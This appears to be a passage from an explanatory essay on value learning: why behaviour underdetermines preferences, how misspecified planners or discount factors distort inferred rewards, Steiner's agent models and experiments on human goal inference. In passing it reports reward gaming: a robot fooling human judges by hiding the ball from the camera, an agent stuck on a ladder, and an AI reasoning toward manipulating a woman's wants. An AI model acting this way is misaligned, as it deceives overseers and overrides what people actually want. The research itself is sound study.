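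Suppose the woman's policy covers three situations, and she always makes the same choice in each. She takes the strawberry on an ordinary afternoon. She takes the biscuit when a guest wants the strawberry, and also late at night, when she is tired. Most people who knew her might say that she likes strawberries better, is polite to guests, and reaches for biscuits out of habit when tired. The table gives the rewards for this sensible explanation and three rivals, with the strawberry's reward first and the biscuit's second.

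| Situation | She takes | Sensible pair | Rational planner | Reversed planner | Planner that ignores the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | strawberry | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Guest wants the strawberry | biscuit | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Late at night | biscuit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The rational planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. To fit it to the woman's behaviour, the observer gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so on this explanation she never makes a mistake. The reversed planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. The observer gives $-1$ to whatever she does, so she gets everything wrong. The last planner returns her policy whatever the reward function is, so the observer can set all the rewards to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs of planner and reward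 function "degenerate".

The observer can also negate both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair. The negative of a planner $p$ is the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. On this interpretation, the woman dislikes strawberries, reliably picks the worse option by day, and gets the food she wants only late at night, when habit happens to lead her to it.

All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly in all three situations, but they imply different things about how to help her. An AI using the sensible pair would leave a strawberry by her bed, while one using the rational planner would leave a biscuit. An AI using the reversed planner would replace her strawberry with the biscuit in the afternoon, and one using the planner that ignores the reward would have no reason to do anything.

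The same construction works for any reward function $R$, because pairing $R$ with a planner that returns the woman's policy regardless of the reward gives a compatible pair. An observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour without assuming something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

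Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the best policy nor what the person prefers, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More environments don't remove the ambiguity here, because the planner could be flawed in all of them.

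Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the AI must give the woman one of the two foods, and one is worth 1 to her and the other $-1$. The wrong choice gives a loss of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average loss of 1 whichever food she prefers, and no other rule does better in the worst case.

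### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

Start with any compatible pair. A program that outputs the pair can be turned into a program that outputs the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy:

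$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1$$

A program that outputs the policy can also be turned into one that outputs a degenerate pair. For the planner that ignores the reward, the extra lines tell it to follow the policy and set every reward to zero. For the rational planner, they give 1 to whatever the policy does, 0 to everything else, and choose the action with the highest reward. The reversed pair needs two minus signs as well. For each of these pairs,

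$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2$$

Together, the two inequalities imply that a degenerate pair is at most $c_1 + c_2$ longer than any compatible pair, including the true one. In an ordinary programming language, both constants are the length of a few lines of code, while a program for everything a human would do is presumably enormous.

The sensible pair and its negation also differ by only two minus signs, so they are about equally complex. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the woman wants strawberries or wants to avoid them, however simple or complex the sensible pair is.

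These results depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their theorem to languages that can express the basic steps above briefly, and acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. A few bits could also matter in a Bayesian calculation. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is ten bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely. But when two pairs are nearly equal in length, which one is shorter depends on details of the language that have nothing to do with the woman.

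Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that simply follows the policy is also fast. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that an observer could use the planner that ignores the reward in some situations and the rational planner in the rest, and so divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

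They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong answers. One argument is that a complete pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to reproduce such differences exactly. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would then contain information about whoever judged it sensible, as well as the information in the policy.

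This second argument is less secure. The woman's own judgements about her mistakes are part of her policy, and a short program might ask her the right questions and assemble the answers into a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann rightly object that her answers would depend on her history and on the order of the questions, but specifying one order might take only a few lines. If so, the sensible pair would be only slightly more complex than the policy. Occam's razor still wouldn't select it, because the degenerate pairs also need only a few extra lines, so someone would have to decide that these were the right questions to ask.

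### Evidence that the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to an observer who has only a policy and a preference for simplicity. An observer who could also see how a person arrives at a decision would have more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house of kings and tens, which only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice can call, which ends the hand and pays the winner, or fold, which gives Bob the money.

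Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win big, and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards. The two goals assign exactly opposite rewards to every outcome of this hand, yet both lead her to call.

Now suppose Alice is a computer program and an observer can read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other version estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The observer can tell which goal she has from the code, but not from her action in this hand. If Alice were human, people would usually find out by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting those observations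 would already involve many assumptions about how people work.

Looking inside an agent could also reveal wants that never affect its behaviour. One of Christiano's readers imagined an agent with two desires and a faulty connection that lets only one influence its actions, so its policy would not reveal the other. A second reader doubted that such a desire should count, since it may just be something the agent claims to want. The two disagree about what a preference is, so more evidence might not settle the matter.

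Reading Alice's code reveals her goals because the observer trusts its labels. A variable called "P_win" presumably stands for the probability of winning. A brain has no variable names, so an observer has to work out what each pattern of activity represents before using it as evidence about goals. The theorem doesn't exclude such evidence, but it comes from interpreting the activity. An observer who uses the activity only to predict behaviour more accurately just recovers the policy.

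The theorem also allows for what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These rule out the degenerate pairs, but an observer can't derive them from behaviour. Even an assumption as modest as "people usually choose what they like when the choice is easy" would be enough to reject the reversed planner.

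Such assumptions matter even more when an AI can change how someone behaves. A complete policy includes what the woman would do after an advertiser had manipulated her or someone had given her a drug. As with Steiner's heroin, in one compatible pair she is still rational and has a new want, while in another her wants are the same and the drug overrides them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a small probability of the first explanation can be dangerous. Suppose the AI can either leave the woman alone, which is worth 10 by her original wants, or make her pursue something very easy to get. The second option is worth 100 if that is really what she wants, and 9.5 by her original wants. If the AI gives the new want a probability of 1%, the expected value of interfering is $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 = 10.4$. This is more than 10, so the AI would interfere even though it is 99% sure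 that she wouldn't want it to.

### When the assumed planner is nearly right

In practice, researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning assume a particular planner, and they know it is somewhat wrong. They would like a guarantee that a small error in the planner causes only a small error in the inferred reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are tolerable when an observer assumes one of the standard planners. A person has a true reward function $R^*$ and behaves according to a true planner $g$, while the observer assumes a planner $f$. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward function $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The error is tolerable by a lenient test if $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same best policies, and by a strict test if they rank all policies in the same order.

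An observer who assumes that people are perfectly rational has no guarantee of passing either test if that assumption is wrong in any way. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality passes the lenient test whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The woman could be moody, or make certain mistakes more often than others, as long as the best action was still her most common one in every situation. She violates this condition with the biscuits at night, when her usual choice is the worse one.

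An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can pass the strict test if the only error is in the value of $\beta$. As in the plate example, doubling $\beta$ halves every inferred gap in value but keeps the order. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people value some randomness in their choices as well as reward. An observer who uses it can pass the strict test if the only error is in the weight people give to randomness.

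None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. In 2023, Skalse and Abate still expected that if these errors were small, the inferred reward function would presumably be similar to the true one. To check this, they needed a way to measure how wrong a reward function is.

The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is a poor measure of how accurately an observer has inferred someone's preferences. Suppose the strawberry is worth 2 to the woman and the biscuit 1. An observer who infers 20 and 10 has her preferences right but is about 20 away from the true values, while an observer who infers 1 and 2 has them backwards and is only about 1.4 away.

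*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a measure called STARC, which removes such irrelevant differences before comparing reward functions. It first replaces each reward function with the smallest one that ranks policies identically, without rescaling. For a single choice between two foods with true rewards of 2 and 1, this means subtracting the average, which gives 0.5 and $-0.5$. STARC then divides each number by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.71 and $-0.71$. The distance between two reward functions is half the Euclidean distance between their results. Rewards of 20 and 10 also become 0.71 and $-0.71$, so their distance from the true rewards is 0. Rewards of 1 and 2 become $-0.71$ and 0.71, at a distance of 1, the maximum. A reward function that treats all policies as equally good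 is always 0.5 away from one that doesn't.

The STARC distance also bounds the harm an error can do. If an AI switches policies because the inferred rewards favour the new one, the loss under the true rewards is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes.

With this measure, Skalse and Abate showed that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to infer rewards within a distance $\epsilon$ of the truth if and only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with rewards at most $\epsilon$ away from the true ones. The person's biases must therefore have the same effect on behaviour as a small change in tastes. A slight habit of overvaluing biscuits would meet this condition, but many human biases don't seem to.

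Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. With $\beta = 1$, the woman takes the strawberry 50.1% of the time if it is worth 0.004 more to her than the biscuit, and 49.9% of the time if it is worth 0.004 less. An observer who misjudges the frequency by a fifth of a percentage point could get her preference backwards, giving a STARC distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose output changes continuously with the rewards, including the Boltzmann planner, has this problem. The mistake hardly matters to her in this example because she has almost nothing to gain or lose, but the STARC distance is still large because it measures error relative to that small amount.

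### A discount factor that is off by one hundredth

Errors in the discount factor are more worrying. Suppose the woman can eat a biscuit now, for a reward of 1, or spend today picking strawberries, for a reward of 0, and eat them tomorrow, for a reward of 2. Her discount factor is 0.90, so going picking is worth $0 + 0.90 \times 2 = 1.80$. An observer who knows her $\beta$ can tell from how often she goes picking that it is worth 0.80 more to her than the biscuit. But the observer wrongly thinks her discount factor is 0.91, and looks for rewards that make going picking worth 1.80 with that factor.

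| | Picking | Eating | Value of going picking at 0.91 | Value of going picking at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| Candidate A | −0.02 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Candidate B | −91.02 | 102 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

Both candidates fit her behaviour exactly under the observer's assumption. Candidate A is almost right. In candidate B, picking strawberries is dreadful and eating them is wonderful, and the two nearly cancel out. At her real discount factor, going picking is worth less than the biscuit under candidate B, so an AI that used candidate B would give her the biscuit.

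This happens because her behaviour doesn't show when a reward arrives. An observer can move reward from today to tomorrow at the exchange rate set by the assumed discount factor without changing the predicted behaviour. If that rate is slightly wrong, each transfer leaves a small error, and the observer can transfer any amount.

Skalse and Abate prove that the problem affects all three standard planners in any environment where actions affect what happens next. However small the mistake in the discount factor, the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5, the same error as concluding that the person doesn't care about anything. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to know the true value exactly.

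Still, this is a worst-case result. Few people would believe candidate B, and an observer who started out with a preference for moderate rewards would choose candidate A. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of these results. But the restriction could exclude the true reward function, since some people really do put up with things they hate for the sake of things they love. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan derived a more favourable bound under stronger assumptions. The theorems show that data and the usual planners don't provide the guarantee on their own, but not how often an ordinary learning algorithm would end up with something like candidate B.

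The same thing can happen when the observer is wrong about how actions change the world. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone on a slippery grid who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. One reward function could give 1 for each outcome, and another could give $-1$ for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1, so they produce the same behaviour on slippery ground. On dry ground, where every attempt goes straight, the first rewards stepping right and the second penalises it.

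In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even when the assumed planner is correct, the inferred rewards may rank policies in the opposite order from the true rewards once the dynamics or the discount factor changes. An observer who understood the slippery ground perfectly would still have this problem on dry ground. This seriously limits value learning, which has to work in new situations such as the offer of the strawberry-taste device.

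### Mistaking means for ends

Planners can also be wrong about what people are comparing when they choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

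They study what happens when an AI confuses the reward of a situation with its value, which includes the rewards it leads to later. In their definition, the learned reward function $\hat r$ is equivalent, apart from its scale and zero point, to a mixture

$$(1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy, and $\lambda$ is the degree of confusion.

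Their example has three states, which could stand for idle, weeding and harvest days in the woman's strawberry garden. An idle day has a reward of 0. If she is willing to work, each idle day has a 1% chance of being followed by a weeding day, which she dislikes and which has a reward of $-1$. After a day of weeding, she can go on to the harvest, which has a reward of 100, or weed for another day. After the harvest, the garden is idle again. If she always goes on to the harvest, her average reward is 0.97 a day.

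Weeding has a high value because the harvest comes next. It is worth about 97 more than an idle day, while the harvest is worth about 99 more. Suppose the AI's learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value. Measured from an idle day, weeding now scores about 1.9 instead of $-1$, and the harvest still scores about 100. Endless weeding would average 1.9 a day, but going on to the harvest would average only 1.0, because the garden is then idle for a long time. An AI that maximised the learned reward would therefore keep her weeding for ever, which is the worst possible result for her. With these numbers, this happens whenever value makes up more than about 2% of the learned reward.

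Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, this happens in their example if the harvest is valuable and rare enough. They also show how an AI could become confused. A standard method for learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards along each of two short paths and tend to choose the path with the higher total. If people also consider where each path leads, and the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. In the garden, with the 1% chance of weeding, this leads to endless weeding whenever the harvest is worth more than about 1.01.

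The learned rewards in this case predict the woman's choices between steps perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind would only confirm them. To find the error, an observer would have to question the assumption that she was comparing immediate rewards.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect similar failures wherever a very good state is hard to revisit and an unpleasant step towards it is easy to repeat, but they leave the general theorem for later work. An earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues gives some support for this expectation. Their AI played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with rewards learned from human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the AI climbed to the top rung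 and stayed there.

### What more accurate prediction can add

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume a perfect record of behaviour, so predicting behaviour more accurately with a physical model of a person can't by itself settle what that person prefers. It can help an observer who has already assumed a planner. Better data would reduce the sampling errors that can reverse a weak preference, and a better model of the world would reduce mistakes about the consequences of actions.

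An agent model can determine preferences only by making assumptions about the planner and about which rewards are plausible. Slightly wrong assumptions may cause a small error in the inferred preferences, as a wrong $\beta$ does, or a very large one, as a wrong discount factor can. Adding detail to the model helps to the extent that it corrects assumptions that strongly affect the inferred preferences.

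People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A value learner might be able to use those assumptions if researchers can identify them.

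## Choosing one agent model among many, and how people read each other's goals

When a person's behaviour fits many agent models, an AI needs a rule for choosing among them. Steiner proposes scoring the models by how much they help an observer predict the person, then adjusting the result according to people's own views about how they should be modelled. People already choose among such models whenever they guess what someone is trying to do. Psychologists have found that people do this in a fairly regular way, at least in simple laboratory tasks.

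### Competent preferences

Steiner calls a preference "competent" when an observer can reliably predict a person across a wide range of situations by modelling them as an agent with that preference. His example is preferring two bananas to one. If his answer would change with the order of the arguments or the phrasing of the question, the preference is not very competent, even if he sincerely says he has it.

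A person can have a competent preference that he never satisfies. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time may still competently prefer two, if assuming so helps explain how he has reacted to getting one. Competence also differs from importance, since people can be hazy about a value they care deeply about and perfectly consistent about something trivial.

Steiner compares these preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is a useful regularity that holds only under certain conditions, and it fails when a gas is close to turning liquid. It is much narrower in scope than the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers the known particles and most of the forces between them. "She prefers strawberries" can be useful in the same way as the gas law, without a model of everything else the woman does.

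Steiner suggests that one way to measure competence is to count the bits a model saves in predicting someone over some period, then subtract the bits needed to state the model. In an invented example, suppose the woman makes 1,000 choices between two foods. An observer who can only guess needs one bit to record each choice, or 1,000 bits in all. A simple agent model that takes 20 bits to state predicts her correctly 90% of the time. Each choice then takes about 0.469 bits to record on average, as with the exceptions in Dennett's dot pictures at 10% noise, so the model saves about 531 bits and scores about 511. A perfect physical model would save all 1,000 bits, but if it took a billion bits to state, it would score about minus one billion. The table adds a more detailed agent model, which takes 5,000 bits to state and is right 95% of the time.

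| Choices observed | Simple agent model | Detailed agent model | Perfect physical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 511 | −4,286 | −999,999,000 |
| 100,000 | 53,080 | 66,360 | −999,900,000 |
| 4 billion | 2.12 billion | 2.85 billion | 3.00 billion |

The physical model overtakes the simple agent model after about 2.1 billion choices, and the detailed agent model after about 3.5 billion. At one choice a second, day and night, the woman would need 68 years to make 2.1 billion. But an AI that also had to predict her eye movements and heartbeat would collect data much faster.

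The winning model therefore depends on the amount of data, even though the woman's tastes are the same in every row. With enough data, physics scores best, but it has no term for what she wants. Steiner avoids this by considering only "agent-shaped" models. That restriction is an assumption separate from the score, and he admits that his definition of the set is "somewhat magical". By "magic" he means a step that should be possible but that nobody yet knows how to do.

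The score can't always distinguish between agent models either. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a model of a woman who likes strawberries and usually picks the food she prefers scores almost the same as a model of a woman who dislikes them and usually picks the food she likes less. The set of agent-shaped models has to exclude the second model in advance. Steiner also wants the models to have something like human limitations. He doesn't take the actions that would cure cancer, although they are physically possible, and an AI shouldn't conclude from this that he favours cancer. For now, he relies on common sense about which actions are really available to a person.

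### What counts as an agent

Several mathematical papers propose candidates for the missing definition. *Agents and Devices* (2018) divides physical systems into agents and "devices", its term for everything else, and gives a way for a mechanical observer to compute the subjective probability that a system is an agent. This probability depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently it can apply agent and device explanations, so two AIs could watch the woman make the same 1,000 choices and disagree about whether she is an agent.

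*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals, rather than comparing how well different models predict its behaviour. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the situation and has to form beliefs about the rest. Under this test, a physical model can't beat an agent model, however much data there is, because the agent model is an interpretation of the physical one. But *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. It also casts doubt on whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. An AI using the consistency test would therefore still have to choose among the interpretations that pass.

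A simpler approach is to search the AI's model of the world for whatever looks most like an agent, and infer its goals. *Finding Goals in the World Model* describes such a plan. It assumes that the first AI with general abilities will resemble EfficientZero, a system that learned video games by planning inside its own learned model of them, but with a much larger world model and better search. Designers would identify human values within the world model, then use inverse reinforcement learning to direct the AI's choice of policy. The plan draws on PreDCA, a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy. It involves using a simple classifier to narrow down which programs in the world model could be the human operator, then searching those programs for intelligent ones.

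The classifier matters because without it, the most agent-like thing in the woman's life might be the supermarket chain, which pursues profit more consistently than she pursues anything. Steiner thinks searching for things that are agent-like and explain a lot is a good way to start imagining a solution, because the criteria are simple and tractable. But he objects that the search doesn't model people the way they want to be modelled. If he had plenty of time to interact with such an AI, see how it modelled him and build tools to correct it, he would end up with different criteria.

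### Preferences about being modelled

A meta-preference, in Steiner's sense, is a preference about how others infer, weigh or reconcile one's preferences. Suppose the woman says that eating biscuits late at night is a bad habit and doesn't show what she wants. She is asking others to model her as having a habit, although a model in which she wants the biscuits would predict her behaviour equally well.

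Meta-preferences are also supposed to settle how much detail a model should have. Steiner likes dancing, which he thinks of as one of the chunks that make up his day, like taking the bus. He also likes the taste of sugar, which he thinks of as a brief sensation, like stretching his back. An AI has to combine the two preferences, and he is sure that it shouldn't do so by having him stay at home forever eating sugar.

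The most detailed model may not be the best basis for combining them. Steiner doesn't want others to model him in the finest possible detail, because he thinks they would then conclude that whatever he did was what he wanted, or that he wants to follow the laws of physics. The AI could use its most accurate model to predict the world and plan, and a different model, shaped by people's opinions about how they should be modelled, to decide what they want.

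Steiner accepts that this procedure is circular, since the AI needs a model of the woman to learn how she wants to be modelled. The AI begins with a rough model, infers some meta-preferences from her words and actions, revises the model, and repeats. Somebody must still give it a starting point, for example by telling it to learn the values of humans rather than those of evolution, and that starting point partly determines the result. Steiner would like to understand this process better, to make sure that the result is sensible.

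It is also unclear how an AI would represent meta-preferences. A language model can easily state that praising bank robbery is bad, but it can't easily use a written description of how someone wants to be modelled to change how it models them. A reinforcement learner with an explicit model of itself might make that change more easily, but Steiner sees less reason to expect it to learn human preferences reliably.

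### When the models disagree

An AI could keep many models of the woman rather than one. Steiner uses these models to define a preference's domain of validity, which is the range of situations where models that include some version of the preference roughly agree. Alternatively, the AI could keep a single model with a warning about where it fails, as when a physics teacher says that Newton's mechanics fails above a tenth of the speed of light. A warning is easier to remember, but an observer who compares models can discover limits that nobody has written down.

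The models have to match on what she wants, not just on what she will do. Two models might predict the same behaviour everywhere and still differ completely on whether she would be better off in some new situation. In Steiner's terms, that situation lies outside the domain of validity.

An AI may have an incentive to go there anyway. Steiner imagines an AI with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that went by the average would serve this meal rather than one that all ten models rated 8. Steiner would give more weight to the lower ratings, or even mark a meal down because its ratings differ. A strict version of this approach would judge each option by its lowest rating, so it would serve the meal rated 8. It would also have prevented the AI from interfering with the woman in Armstrong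 and Mindermann's example, where a 1% chance that a manipulated want was genuine was enough to justify doing so.

Steiner argues that this caution makes sense only if there is no single correct model of a person. If there were one and the AI didn't know which it was, the AI should average the models, weighted by their probability. This argument may be too strong, because an AI that searches through many possible meals will tend to find the ones its models overrate, and someone who believed in a single correct model could want protection against that too.

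Caution also has drawbacks. A reader pointed out that every option may be unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technology. Steiner had already acknowledged that proposals to avoid large effects on the world could be a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to transform the galaxy. Judging each option by its lowest rating from any model could also rule out everything if the AI considered enough strange models, so somebody would have to decide which models are reasonable enough to include.

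Steiner uses the same picture to reinterpret Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In one of his examples, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of litter the dolphins removed from their pool. The dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces. We can easily say what went wrong, because we predict the trainers' behaviour much better if we suppose they wanted a clean pool than if we suppose they wanted a lot of small pieces.

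Researchers often apply Goodhart's law to value learning by comparing what an AI has inferred with a person's true values, which Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart. Even a close approximation may then lead to disaster, because an AI that optimises it hard will look for the places where it differs from the true values. In Relative Goodhart, there are no true values to compare with. An AI fails when it pushes one model of a person's values into disagreement with other reasonable models, especially those that people find obvious when they talk about those values.

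*Goodhart*, the last post in Steiner's series, mentions a case where this happened. People tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by judging what it did, and it fooled them by putting its hand between the camera and the ball. The robot succeeded under a model in which people want whatever earns their approval, but failed under one in which they want a robot that picks up balls, which is what any of them would have said they wanted. An AI that kept both models could notice this difference.

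The advantage of the relative version is that an AI can compare two models it has, whereas nobody can check a model against the true values, because nobody has access to them. However, the comparison can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If every model uses the same slightly wrong discount factor, they may all give the same wrong answer about what the woman wants, so an AI needs models that rest on different assumptions.

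One of Steiner's readers proposed talking about preferences instead of models. People have many preferences, such as saving lives and not killing anyone, and these conflict in strange cases. Steiner accepted the rephrasing, but not the further idea that each preference is a small agent in the mind that bargains with the others. He expects something more like ten thousand overlapping models, most of them simple patterns that don't bargain.

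*Goodhart* ends with a list of problems that Steiner has not solved. He doesn't know how to push an AI towards agent-shaped models of people, how to find such models inside a large model of the world, or how to compare preferences from models with different vocabularies, which the AI would have to do to combine dancing with sugar. He also leaves open how to turn meta-preferences into changes in the learning procedure, how simple the AI's starting point could be, what feedback people would have to give, and whether the AI should plan with its models of people's values or with its native ontology. He thinks these problems are hard but is optimistic about most of them. When a reader asked whether he had formalised the process, he said that a formal version would for now just hide the difficult parts in parameters, such as a measure of how agent-shaped a model is.

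### Dots in a maze

People infer each other's goals from their actions every day. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people do this by assuming that others plan more or less rationally and working backwards from actions to goals.

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched a small circle move around a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The letters A, B and C marked three possible goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The experimenters told the volunteers that each circle was an intelligent alien moving towards a goal. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien reached its goal, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

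Baker and colleagues modelled the alien as choosing its moves by the Boltzmann formula, with a penalty for distance, and used Bayes' rule to infer its goal. In a simplified example with invented numbers, going round the wall is two steps longer than using the gap if the alien wants to reach B, but one step shorter if it wants to reach A. With $\beta = 0.5$, an alien heading for B would go round with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%, and one heading for A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. If an observer initially thought A and B equally likely, then after seeing the alien go round they would give A a probability of $62/(62+27)$, or about 70%.

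The volunteers reasoned in much the same way. When an alien had gone around a wall with a gap in it, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even though its latest steps fit either goal. They seem to have considered what the alien would have done if it had wanted B.

In the second experiment, another 16 volunteers saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had at some earlier point. In the third, 23 volunteers watched an alien reach a goal from one or more starting points, then predicted its route from a new one. In some versions, the alien kept making a detour through the same square. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and the volunteers' average ratings, calculated with a method that guards against overfitting.

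| What the model assumes about the alien | Goal now | Goal earlier | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a subgoal on the way to its final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a rule of thumb that involves hardly any reasoning about plans. In the first experiment, it does almost as well as the best model, because most paths suggest the same goal under any of the models' assumptions. It fails on paths where the important evidence is a short cut the alien passed up some time ago. In the third experiment, only the model with subgoals does well.

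The third experiment also suggests how people avoid overly complicated explanations. As Baker and colleagues point out, infinitely many goals fit any behaviour, and an observer can explain every wobble in a path by adding another subgoal. Suppose that a man takes a slightly crooked route home from work. He probably just wanted to get home, not to visit each corner he passed. If he passes the market on his way home from the doctor's as well as from work, a stop at the market becomes a much better explanation. The successful model gives complex goals a lower prior probability, so it favours them only when they explain enough of the behaviour. Judging by their predictions, the volunteers also inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was long and when the alien repeated it from different starting points.

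This is close to Steiner's score, which balances predictive usefulness against complexity. But the experimenters told the volunteers to think of the circles as intelligent, and in the first two experiments they also marked the possible goals. The volunteers never had to decide whether the circle was an agent, or whether it might be trying to avoid the letters. So the experiments are good evidence about how people choose among ordinary agent models, but they give little evidence about how people come to consider only those models.

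Research on infants suggests that part of people's ability to read goals is very old. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants between six and 12 months old watched simple shapes move. The infants could work out the surroundings, the action or the goal from the other two. Adults get a strong impression that the shapes in such displays have minds, even when asked not to interpret them that way.

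### Reading someone's goal from a failure

The Boltzmann formula treats every mistake as a slip in choosing an action. People also fail because they didn't plan far enough ahead or because they muddled the details of their goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that allows for all three kinds of mistake. Its simulated agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. The agent occasionally performs an unintended action, and it can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

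In their first experiment, 20 Americans recruited online watched an agent in a maze try to reach one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. The researchers paid participants according to the probability they gave the agent's true goal, and excluded two for poor performance. In one animation, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck at the second. It should have collected two more keys before opening the first door.

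The participants recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never reach that gem. The Boltzmann model's estimate of the goal then shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. An assistant built on the Boltzmann model would have started helping with the wrong goal just when the agent needed help.

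In the second experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Each participant watched ten of the 16 animations, and the researchers analysed answers from 27 of the 32 people they recruited. When the agent spelled "paer", people understood that it was trying to write "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured words like "reap", which the agent could reach from "paer" in fewer moves.

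Across all the animations, the full model's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. These correlations were higher than for the Boltzmann model or for versions with one kind of mistake removed. In the maze, but only when the sole mistakes were slips, simpler models did slightly better. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did well when plans were short-sighted, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves.

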